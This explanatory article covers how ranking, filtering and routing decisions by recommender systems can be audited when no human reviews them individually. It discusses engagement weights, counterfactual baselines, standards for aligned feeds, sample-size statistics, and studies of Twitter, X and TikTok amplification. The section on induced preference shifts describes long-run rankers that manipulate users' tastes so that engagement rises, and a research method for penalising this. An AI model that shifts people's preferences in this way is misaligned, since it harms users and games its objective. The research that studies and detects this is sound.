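# Overseeing AI outputs that no human looks at individually

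## What are ranking, filtering and routing decisions, and why can't they be checked one at a time?

Search engines and social media feeds rank items, putting some at the top and others where few people will scroll. Spam filters move some messages to the spam folder. A chatbot company's servers route each question to one of several AI models. Each of these automated decisions is a background output, meaning a ranking, filtering or routing decision that takes effect without any human reviewing it individually. People write the rules behind these decisions and may look into a few cases after a complaint.

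Ranking puts items in an order. In a social media feed, for example, order matters because people stop scrolling before they reach the end. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) cites a company figure that Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, shortly before Instagram began to rank them. The software that ranks a feed is called a recommender system. It selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting what the user will do with them.

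Filtering means deciding whether an item gets through, as a spam filter does with email. Social networks use similar software to take down posts, and online marketplaces use it to delist products. Demotion falls between filtering and ranking, since the platform leaves a post up but lowers its place in people's feeds.

Routing sends something to one of several destinations. For example, a chatbot service can pass a question to a small, cheap model if the question looks easy and to a larger model if it looks hard. An advertising platform similarly chooses which people see an advertiser's advert. This is routing from the advertiser's point of view, although each user sees the result as a ranking of adverts.

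### How a feed ranker works

Large platforms build their feeds in much the same way. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published code for its "For You" feed and a description of the steps, which closely match Narayanan's general account.

1. Gather candidates. A platform holds far too many posts to examine each one carefully while the user waits, so a fast and rough search first cuts them down, typically to a few hundred. X draws on recent posts from accounts the user follows and on posts from everywhere else that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen.
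2. Predict the user's actions. For every remaining post, a trained model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it and so on. X lists fifteen such actions, among them blocking the author and reporting the post.
3. Add the predictions up with weights. Each action has a weight, a number that expresses how much it counts. The score of a post is the sum, over all actions, of the weight times the predicted probability. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights and pull the score down.
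4. Reorder. X lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so that one person does not fill the feed, then sorts the posts and keeps the highest.
5. Show. A last filter takes out deleted posts, spam and gore, and the rest appears on the screen. What the user does next becomes part of the history from which the model makes its later predictions.

The actions measured in the second step (clicks, likes, replies, watch time) are together called engagement. Companies also have other aims, such as advertising revenue and users who are still content a year later. According to Narayanan, companies focus on engagement because nobody has a good way to connect a single choice of post with those distant results, whereas engagement gives the system feedback on every post it shows.

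Machine learning produces the predictions, but people set the weights by hand, at least in the Facebook system that Narayanan describes. A small example with two invented posts, A and B, shows how much the weights can matter. It counts only likes and replies, with a like worth 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply is worth 10 | Score if a reply is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
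| Post A | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 |
| Post B | 4% | 1.5% | 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.19 | 0.04 + 0.075 = 0.115 |

Post B ranks first if a reply is worth 10, but post A ranks first if a reply is worth 5. The posts and the predictions are the same in both cases, and a person reading either feed would see nothing wrong with it. But the weight applies to every user and every post, so the higher setting promotes posts that draw replies across the whole platform. If those posts are mostly quarrels, people will see more quarrels.

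Something similar happened at Facebook, which in 2018 began to rank posts by a score called "meaningful social interactions", saying it wanted to show people more from friends and family and less from media and brands. According to documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan thinks the change probably helped posts that provoke comments, including divisive ones, though he says only more internal documents could settle this.

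### The volume, and why sampling does not solve the problem

An exposure is one appearance of an item to an account, and there are too many exposures for people to review each one. YouTube (2026) reports that Shorts, its short-video format, averages 200 billion views a day. Views only roughly measure ranking decisions, since some people arrive from a link or a search. Still, at one second per view, checking one day's views would take nearly seven million people a full eight-hour shift. There is also no time for a person to check an advert before each exposure. According to Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026), an advert system has to retrieve and rank thousands of adverts within milliseconds and process millions of candidates per second.

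The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) provides an official count of filtering decisions by requiring online platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows about 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over a rolling 180-day period. Of these decisions, 43% were fully automated, or roughly nine million a day. Most of them have little to do with political speech or abuse. In Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a re-aggregation of the same records, a few marketplaces dominate the totals, and Google Shopping delists products hundreds of millions of times a month.

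At ten seconds per decision, about 3,200 full-time reviewers could check nine million decisions a day. They wouldn't need to check them all, because a random sample of 2,000 is enough to estimate the share of bad decisions to within about two percentage points, whether the total is a million or a trillion. Sampling can therefore deal with the volume, but it works only when a reviewer who looks at a decision can recognise a bad one, and for background outputs reviewers often can't.

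### The items that never appeared

A reviewer who opens a feed sees only the posts that the system selected. To judge whether one of them deserved its place, the reviewer would also need to see the several hundred other candidates and the orders in which they could all have appeared. The user sees one ordering, but Dean Eckles testified to the US Senate that 100 available items allow more than 10<sup>156</sup>, far more than there are atoms in the universe (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2021).

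Filters leave even less evidence to check, because people don't complain about a message they never knew existed, and a feed with a missing post looks like any other feed. When a chatbot routes a question to a small model, the user reads that model's answer without knowing what the large model would have written.

All these cases lack a counterfactual, which is what the system would have shown, or what people would have done, if one specified thing had been different. The change can be small (a reply worth 5 instead of 10) or large (no ranking at all). Netflix has built its internal monitoring on counterfactuals. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026) describes a framework, used there for several years, that estimates what the recommender would have done, and what engagement would have followed, without a particular title or a particular decision about the model.

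Any such comparison needs a baseline to compare the system's output against. For feeds, the usual baseline is reverse-chronological order, with the newest post at the top. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* notes that such a feed is easy to build and that users can always tell why they are seeing a given post. But reverse-chronological order is also a ranking rule with its own biases, so the choice of baseline is open to dispute.

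### Faults that are in no single item

Even a reviewer who had the feed, the rejected candidates and the predictions would learn very little from checking one decision. If a user scrolls past a post, that doesn't show whether a predicted 10% chance of a like was accurate, because accuracy can only be measured over many cases. Telling a 1.5% reply rate from a 0.5% one takes about 1,500 showings of each post, given a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, but an individual user normally sees each post once.

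Most recommendations also fail to engage the user. Narayanan writes that users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. One failed recommendation therefore doesn't show that the ranker is broken. He thinks these systems are imprecise about individuals but accurate in the aggregate, and that they have most of their power in the aggregate. Overseers have to look for harm at that level too.

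Some faults exist only as a difference between groups. Suppose a filter wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts written in one dialect and 2% of those written in another. Someone reading through the removed posts would see only the kind of mistakes every filter makes. To find the unfairness, they would have to sort the posts by dialect and count both the removed posts and those that stayed up, so that they could compare the two rates. A chatbot router could fail in the same way if it sent questions in clumsy English to the cheaper model more often than equally hard questions in fluent English, even if every answer was acceptable.

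Even a very low error rate can affect many people. *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta's apps had 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026, so a fault that affects one user in ten thousand affects 364,000 people. Small changes can also have disproportionately large effects. Narayanan simulated the spread of a post through a network and then demoted it, lowering the chance that people with the post in their feed would see it. Lowering that chance by 10% hardly changed the post's reach, but lowering it by 20% cut its reach tenfold. This is a toy model and he attaches no importance to the exact numbers, but it suggests how a change too slight to notice in any one feed could decide whether a post spreads widely. The person who wrote the post would have trouble telling that it had been demoted, because followers could still find it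 and reach varies so much from post to post.

### How this differs from reviewing a chatbot's answer

A person who reviews a chatbot's answer can see both the question and the answer. If the answer gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the reviewer can look up the dose, a second reviewer can confirm the error, and either can ask the model again and compare the two answers. Chatbots produce far more text than anyone could read, but most of a sampled answer's faults are visible in the answer itself.

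A sampled exposure (one post shown to one user) usually doesn't contain enough information to judge the ranking decision behind it. Post B may be accurate, polite and legal, but its text doesn't show whether it should have been ranked above post A, for this user and for millions of others.

The line between these decisions and other AI outputs is somewhat blurred. A chatbot that leans slightly to one political side across thousands of answers has a fault that shows only in aggregate, since every answer might pass inspection. But if a feed shows a child a video promoting self-harm, a single reviewer can recognise the problem at once. Individual review remains useful for catching flagrant items, though it is poor at finding a slight bias spread across many outputs.

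### What an auditor can get at

How much of this someone can investigate depends on their access. A platform's own engineers can read the logs, see the scores and change a weight for a random group of users to measure the effect. Outsiders mostly have black-box access, meaning they can observe a system's outputs for inputs they choose, but not its code, learned parameters or logs. For example, they can open an account, follow certain people and record what appears.

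Published code narrows this gap less than one might expect. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann called X's code less transparent than it first seems, because a trained model now controls the selection and any preferences in it are no longer written out as rules. X's description of the feed gives the scoring formula but not the values of the weights, and those values decided between A and B.

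The remaining methods are statistics over many decisions, test accounts that record what a platform shows them, estimates from logs of past decisions, field experiments on real users, and AI models that read outputs no human reads.

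## What would count as an aligned ranking?

Suppose an auditor finds that a feed contains 20% more political posts than a chronological feed would. The auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether anything is wrong, because some users may want more politics and others may be getting arguments they would rather avoid. To judge the feed, the auditor also needs a standard for what the ranking ought to do.

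Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals people intend it to have. People disagree about what those goals are for a ranking. An aligned ranking could be one that stays close to a neutral baseline, gives users what they say they want, or serves users' wants without shifting them toward wants that are easier to satisfy. It could also be one that benefits society, or that treats users alike if they differ only in a protected trait, such as sex or religion.

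### Closeness to a neutral baseline

A reverse-chronological feed shows users only posts from the accounts they chose to follow, newest first. The platform causes any difference between this feed and its ranked feed, so it is responsible for that difference and nothing else. An auditor can use the chronological feed as a baseline without deciding which posts are good, and can build it from outside the platform with a list of followed accounts and the times of their posts.

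The main objection is that ordering posts by time isn't neutral. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, and one posts 51 times a day while the other 49 post once each. If the user reads the newest 20 posts, about ten will come from the frequent poster, and the user will see nothing from about 40 of the others. The user never asked for this, and anyone who wants attention has a reason to post more often. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, make the same complaint about chronological feeds and add that they make it hard to discover people outside one's own network. X's ranker lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so its feed may differ from the baseline partly because it gives infrequent posters a better chance, and an audit for closeness to the baseline would count that difference as a fault.

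The chronological baseline also isn't independent of the ranker. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that people tend to follow accounts the ranked feed has shown them, and that writers may learn to produce what the ranker promotes. Both effects carry over into the chronological feed, so comparing the two feeds can understate the ranker's effect.

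An auditor could choose another baseline, such as a random selection of posts or everything the followed accounts wrote that week. Each would give a different amplification ratio, the percentage by which a kind of content is more common in the ranked feed than in the baseline.

People also use chronological feeds less. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the companies' own tests. Twitter users kept on a chronological feed had about 38% fewer exposures a day in late 2021, and partly chronological feeds cut time spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. Whether those users were worse off depends on whether they valued what they missed.

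### What users say they want

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. A ranker that maximises engagement relies on revealed preferences. But people sometimes reply to a post because it annoyed them, and the ranker may then show them more posts like it. The case for stated preferences is that users are the best judges of what they want from a feed, and that they judge better when they stop to think than when they are scrolling.

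Milli and colleagues tested how far the two kinds of preference diverge. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

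The table gives the difference between the engagement and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much answers varied within the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Participants' ratings | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
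| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Overall, then, users liked the engagement feed's choices very slightly better, but they liked its political choices less.

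The researchers then built a third feed for each reader by scoring each of the roughly twenty tweets 1 if the reader wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the ten highest. Tweets in this feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those in the engagement feed, and were less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed, and the researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side.

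That side effect is the main objection to this standard, since people may ask for a feed that confirms what they already think. The evidence for the side effect is limited. Each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to choose from. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The standard is also harder to apply in practice, because platforms have far fewer survey answers than clicks to learn from.

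A later study suggests why what people engage with differs from what they say they want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values expressed in their feeds. They correlated the two on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of the values) to 1 (identical rankings). The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.30. The values that the ranker promoted from among those posts had a slight negative correlation with the users' own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

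Users' likes and reposts agreed with their values, but their replies barely did, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement. But Twitter's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so users who often argue with posts they disagree with could change their feeds substantially. The researchers present this as a possible explanation that still needs to be tested in an experiment, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

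### Wants that the ranking has not changed

A ranker might give people exactly what they want by changing what they want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who hold them click more predictably. A system that maximises engagement over months therefore has an incentive to move users towards those tastes. Engagement figures wouldn't reveal the problem, because a user whose tastes the system had completely replaced would still count as a success.

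Carroll and colleagues propose to check for such shifts before a company releases a new ranker. Their method has three steps.

1. Learn how tastes change. Past logs show which lists of items users saw and what they chose. A model trained on these logs estimates each user's preferences at every point and how they develop. This requires an assumption about how people choose among items, given their preferences.
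2. Simulate the new ranker. The model predicts what a user would choose from the new ranker's list, adds that choice to the user's history, and repeats the process.
3. Compare the result with a "safe shift", a change that the designers are willing to trust. The researchers use two. One is no change at all, and the other is the change that would happen if users saw randomly selected items, which they call the natural preference shift.

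To measure the distance, they represent a user's preferences and each item as lists of numbers. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results gives the item's value to that user. If *x* is the item chosen at time *t*, *u* the user's preferences under the ranker and *s* their preferences under the safe shift, the distance is

D = Σ<sub>t</sub> (u<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub> − s<sub>t</sub> · x<sub>t</sub>),

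averaged over the choices the user might make. For example, if a user now gets a value of 0.9 from a video that they would otherwise have valued at 0.1, that choice adds 0.8. A large total means that people enjoy what they are choosing only because the ranker has changed them.

The researchers tested this on simulated users because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. They compared three rankers. One was short-sighted and maximised immediate engagement. The other two used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to maximise their scores over the long run, and one of these also lost points for moving users away from the safe shifts. The table gives the value of the items users chose, according to three sets of preferences.

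| Ranker | By users' current preferences | By their original preferences | By their preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run ranker had the highest engagement, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing from what they ended up choosing. The penalty fixed this but lowered engagement by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight. When they used preferences estimated from logs instead of the true ones, the method still put the penalised ranker ahead of the unpenalised one but underestimated the gap.

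These results show that the method can detect manipulation where it exists, but not how common it is, because the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation. The deeper objection is that people's tastes change all the time, often for the better. If someone learns to enjoy opera through a recommender, a rule against induced preference shifts would count that as damage. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will penalise some harmless rankers. Random items are also an odd model of how tastes develop naturally, since people don't find music or news at random.

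The later studies of Twitter and X bear on this only indirectly. Epstein and colleagues describe a loop in which users reply to posts they disagree with, the ranker shows them more such posts, and they reply again. This loop needs no long-run planning by the ranker. It would change what people see, but the researchers didn't track whether it also changed what people valued. To find out, an auditor would have to question the same people repeatedly while varying their feeds.

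### Equal treatment

Most people agree that a jobs feed shouldn't hide well-paid jobs from women. *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* (Cen and Shah, 2020) turns this kind of rule into a test that an auditor can run with black-box access. The test covers any rule of the form "the system should behave similarly for input *x* and input *x′*", where the two inputs describe users who differ in only one stated way. Its examples are adverts that shouldn't depend on sexual orientation and medical advice on COVID-19 that shouldn't depend on political leaning. The users can be hypothetical, so the auditor needs no personal data.

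The auditor runs the system on both inputs and gets two feeds of *m* posts each. Next, the auditor fits the same statistical model to each feed and measures how far apart the two sets of estimates are, giving more weight to differences that the posts reveal clearly. The system fails if the result reaches

(2/m) × χ²(1 − ε),

where ε is the false-alarm rate that the auditor will accept and χ² is a standard statistical threshold that depends on ε and on how many features the model has.

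Suppose the model has one feature, the political slant of medical articles, and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The χ² threshold is then 3.84. With 100 articles per feed, the system fails if the two average slants differ by 0.28 SD or more, where the SD is the spread of slant within a feed. With only 20 articles per feed, the gap can reach 0.62 SD before the system fails, so a pass on a small sample is weak evidence that the feeds have similar slants.

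Cen and Shah want the test to protect users' decisions, although the auditor never observes any. They therefore imagine the "most gullible user", whose beliefs depend entirely on the feed. If even this user would form nearly the same beliefs from both feeds, then real users, who are more sceptical or stubborn, should too. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the feeds are long and that the system draws each post independently. Real rankers break the independence assumption when they avoid repeating an author or a topic.

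A platform can also pass the test by adding variety to each feed. In the example, doubling the spread of slant within each feed doubles the gap that the test allows between the averages. Cen and Shah welcome this because it gives platforms a reason to show each side some of the other side's sources. But a platform could also keep the same average gap and hide it among more varied posts.

The hardest part is constructing the two users. If an auditor changes only the field marked "sex", the user's purchases, friends and browsing history may still reveal it, and the system could discriminate through them and still pass the audit. If the auditor changes the history as well, someone has to decide which parts are due to sex and which are just the person's interests. Cen and Shah leave this problem to research on causation. Passing the audit also doesn't show that a feed treats users well, since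 one that made everyone equally angry would pass.

The same calculation can apply to other standards. The auditing procedure in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) compares the platform's feed for one user with a baseline feed for the same user. *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022) includes both kinds of comparison as separate audits, and a system could pass either one and fail the other.

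### Good effects on society

A feed affects people who never see it. If it leads users to despise their neighbours, those neighbours suffer without having had any say in its settings. This is the best argument for judging a ranking by its social effects, even when its users are satisfied. In the feed that Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences, for example, users got more of what they wanted, but attacks on the other side continued.

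Small changes to a ranking might help. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between tweets that readers wanted equally by preferring those without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and no longer favoured the reader's own side more than the other feeds did. Northwestern University (2026) reports that lowering the rank of extremely frequent posters and toxic posts reduced users' exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment.

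The objection is that someone has to decide what is good for society, and a platform that decides this for millions of people has a great deal of power. Even "less hostility" is a contentious goal. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) describes a score for constructive posts that rises with reasoning, personal experience, curiosity and respect, and falls with scapegoating, toxicity and moral outrage. It says anger can be constructive, but a post about police brutality may well express moral outrage, and a lower score could make a real injustice less visible. The article also acknowledges that Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi have different conflicts, so a single definition won't suit them all.

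### Letting users set the ranking

One response to these disagreements is to let each user choose. Bonsai, a system from Princeton University, builds feeds on the social network Bluesky from a user's description in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into a list of sources and rules for what to include or exclude. Bonsai then collects posts, uses a language model to score how well they match the user's wishes, and orders them by the user's chosen mix of relevance, recency and popularity. The user can edit every stage.

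El Malki and colleagues tried Bonsai with 15 Bluesky users over several weeks. Participants found new material and filtered out irrelevant or toxic posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. Participants also wanted to see how the system worked before trusting it. Princeton Engineering's *What happens when social media users take back control?* quotes Manoel Horta Ribeiro, one of the researchers, on the "messiness" of giving users this kind of agency. A study of 15 volunteers can show that such a feed is usable, but not whether most people would make the effort. Bluesky has since released Attie, its own tool for describing a feed in words (The Letter Two, *Bluesky Thinks AI Can Fix What Platforms Broke on Social Media*, 2026).

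MySky, a project of Jonathan Stray of the University of California, Berkeley and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University, takes less effort to use. It is a ready-made Bluesky feed with sliders that let users set how much comes from people they follow and how much from popular posts elsewhere, how far back to look, and how much weight to give predicted engagement and constructiveness. A separate panel explains why a given post appeared. AT Protocol's *MySky* put the feed's audience at more than 60,000 people a day in September 2026.

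Giving users sliders doesn't remove the need for a standard. MySky weights engagement and constructiveness equally until the user changes them, and DiResta and Kramer stress how powerful default settings are. Users can adjust how much constructiveness counts, but the developers still define it. Stray (2026), in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms*, defines a good algorithm as controllable, transparent, informative, trustworthy, constructive "and more", and leaves conflicts among these aims to the settings.

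With Bonsai, the user also depends on a language model to interpret their request. If the model wrongly rejects posts about a neighbourhood the user cares about, the user is unlikely to notice. People who choose their own settings can still choose a feed that is bad for others.

### A feed that passes and fails

Suppose a town is arguing about a new road. A platform has 20 recent posts it could show to a resident who supports the road. Ten are by supporters and ten by opponents, and four in each group mock the other side. Like everyone else in town, the resident tells the platform to show only posts from their own side. The platform fills the feed's ten places with the ten posts by supporters.

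If the standard is what the resident said they wanted, this feed is perfect, because they asked for all ten posts. A chronological feed with an even mix would have contained only five of them. If the standard is less hostility between neighbours, the feed fails, because it contains four posts mocking the road's opponents and the chronological feed would have contained two. The platform could replace those four posts, but only with posts by opponents, which the resident asked not to see.

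## What can totals over millions of decisions show?

To find out whether a platform generally favours posts that mock the other side, an auditor has to count such posts in the feeds of thousands of people and compare the count with one from a baseline. This is an aggregate audit, which judges a system by statistics over many decisions rather than by inspecting each one. The auditor must make three choices before counting.

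1. A property of the content, such as being political or hostile. A person or a program has to label every post, and labelling mistakes carry over into the totals.
2. A baseline, usually the chronological feed of the same users or of similar ones.
3. A unit of analysis, meaning whatever counts as one independent observation. It could be an exposure, a user or an author.

The auditor then records exposures in both feeds and compares the share in each that have the property. The result needs an error bar, a range that shows how much it could vary by chance from sample to sample. A common way to get one is the bootstrap. The auditor draws users at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original, then recalculates the result. After a thousand or more rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the error bar.

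The choice of which property to measure matters because a system can do well on one and badly on another. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examines the AI-written answers that Google places on some results pages, using 55,393 searches over 40 days. The sites cited in the answers were more credible than those on the ordinary first page of results, and nearly 30% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. But the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims in the answers, and the credibility of the sources had little to do with whether they supported the claims.

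### Ratios and differences

The amplification ratio compares the two rates by division:

amplification ratio = (rate in ranked feed / rate in baseline feed − 1) × 100%.

If 10% of posts in the chronological feed are political and 12% in the ranked feed, the ratio is 20%. A ratio of 0% means political posts are equally common in both feeds, and −50% means they are half as common in the ranked one. The auditor can also subtract one rate from the other, which here gives an additive difference of 2 percentage points.

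The two measures can rank the same effects differently. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) recorded feeds on X after the 2024 US election. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and had an amplification ratio of 39%. Political posts made up 38% and had a ratio of 14%. But per hundred posts, the ranked feed contained about 1.5 more toxic posts and 5.4 more political posts than the chronological feed. The ratio is a better guide to how strongly the ranker promotes a type of post, and the difference is a better guide to how many more of those posts people see.

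The difference is also more reliable when the content is rare. Suppose an auditor records 1,000 exposures in each feed and finds one toxic post in the baseline and three in the ranked feed. The ratio is 200%. With one more toxic post in the baseline, it would be 50%, and with none, the auditor would have to divide by zero. Across all three cases, the difference stays between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points. Morosini and colleagues therefore switched to differences when they analysed single accounts on single days. Milli and colleagues did much the same for individual authors on Twitter, subtracting the number of an author's tweets in the chronological feeds from the number in the engagement feeds.

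### How many exposures an audit needs

Suppose a ranker raises the share of hostile posts from 10.0% to 10.2%. Someone who reads 500 posts will see 51 hostile ones instead of 50, a difference no reader could notice. But if 100 million people each see 100 posts a day, the ranker adds 20 million views of hostile posts daily.

An auditor can detect this tilt with a large enough sample. For two rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of independent exposures needed from each feed is

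n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.100 and 0.102, the formula gives about 356,000 exposures per feed. Halving the difference between the rates would roughly quadruple that number, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

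Real exposures aren't independent, though. Someone who follows politicians sees many political posts, so their hundredth post adds less information than a new user's first. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of exposures per user and ρ is the correlation between exposures of the same user. With 100 exposures per user and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95. The audit then needs about 2.1 million exposures per feed, from about 21,000 users.

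Recording more posts per user hardly helps. With 1,000 exposures per user, the audit would still need about 18,000 users. Recording both feeds for every user is more efficient, because differences between users then largely cancel out.

### Half a million observations of 67 accounts

An auditor who ignores this dependence can find a bias that isn't there. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, examined the accusation that TikTok "shadow bans" one side of political disputes by quietly showing its videos to fewer people. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They divided views by followers to compare large and small accounts.

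This gave the researchers 556,946 observations. When they treated each one as independent, they found a gap between the sides that chance alone would produce less than once in 10<sup>140</sup> attempts. But the observations were not independent, because a video's view count changes little from one hour to the next and videos from one account share an audience. When the researchers reduced each account to a single value, the gap disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

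TikTok could still be biased in ways the study couldn't detect. Ibrahim and Girmay had so few accounts that they could rule out only moderate or large effects, and they had too few videos on immigration enforcement to draw any conclusion about that topic. Views also depend on how audiences react, not just on the ranker. But the method could detect large differences, since it showed that videos opposing Trump or supporting the Palestinians drew more reactions per view.

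Choosing the right unit usually widens the error bars. Morosini and colleagues had over 200,000 exposures but only 14 types of user, so they drew their bootstrap samples from the types rather than the exposures. They estimated that toxic posts were amplified by 39%, with an error bar from 14% to 70%.

### Twitter's own experiment

Only a platform can assign its users to feeds at random. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

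The study covered tweets from 3,634 accounts of national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the UK and the US between April and August 2020. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio, which counted people rather than posts, was the percentage by which a user with the ranked feed was more likely than a user without it to see at least one of a party's tweets on a given day.

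Every party reached more people through the ranked feed, and some reached more than three times as many. In six of the seven countries, the main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%. In the UK, the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany, the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than mainstream parties in the same country.

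The differences in reach between parties are more informative than the high overall level. In Twitter's later tests, people with a chronological feed saw far fewer tweets, so a ranked feed could raise almost any party's reach just by getting people to see more tweets.

Huszár and colleagues found no significant link between party and amplification when they compared individual politicians instead of whole parties. Both results can be true because politicians' audiences overlap. Suppose a party has two politicians, and each reaches 100 people in the chronological feed and 150 in the ranked one, a gain of 50%. If they reach the same 100 people in the chronological feed but two separate groups of 150 in the ranked one, the party's reach grows from 100 to 300, a gain of 200%. If their audiences don't overlap in either feed, the party's reach grows from 200 to 300, a gain of 50%. Two parties can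 therefore have very different amplification ratios even if the ranker amplifies all their politicians equally.

The researchers also studied tweets linking to American news articles, and the results depended on whose ratings of the outlets' political bias they used. Under one organisation's ratings, partisan outlets on both sides gained more than centrist ones, and the right gained slightly more than the left. Under another organisation's ratings, the partisan left gained much less than most other groups.

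The experiment couldn't explain why the right had an advantage. Twitter said in 2021 that the study had identified what was happening, but that finding out why was much harder because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform. The parties may have used Twitter differently.

The ranker also affected the holdout group indirectly, since its members read tweets shared by people who had the ranked feed. Huszár and colleagues expected this to make the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect. Twitter had also used the comparison to adjust the ranker over the years, so the experiment didn't test one fixed system.

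### Why right-leaning accounts gained

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, 2025) looked for a reason in the feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, four months after Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). Since most participants leaned left, the researchers matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar people who leaned left. They then counted how many of these 376 people had each account in their chronological feed and how many had it in their ranked feed.

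Musk's account went from 94 people to 179. The Associated Press, a news agency, lost 40 people and *The New York Times* lost 33. Right-leaning accounts generally gained and left-leaning ones lost, whether the feed belonged to a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

The researchers then fitted a regression to data on 2,667 accounts. This statistical model estimates how each characteristic relates to the outcome when the others stay the same. Accounts that Musk had replied to or reposted gained visibility, as did those that posted more "agitating" tweets, which stir up conflict. Once the model included such characteristics, right-leaning accounts no longer gained more visibility than neutral ones. The right-leaning accounts had posted more agitating tweets, and Musk had interacted with 99 of these accounts, about twice as many as expected if he had ignored political leaning.

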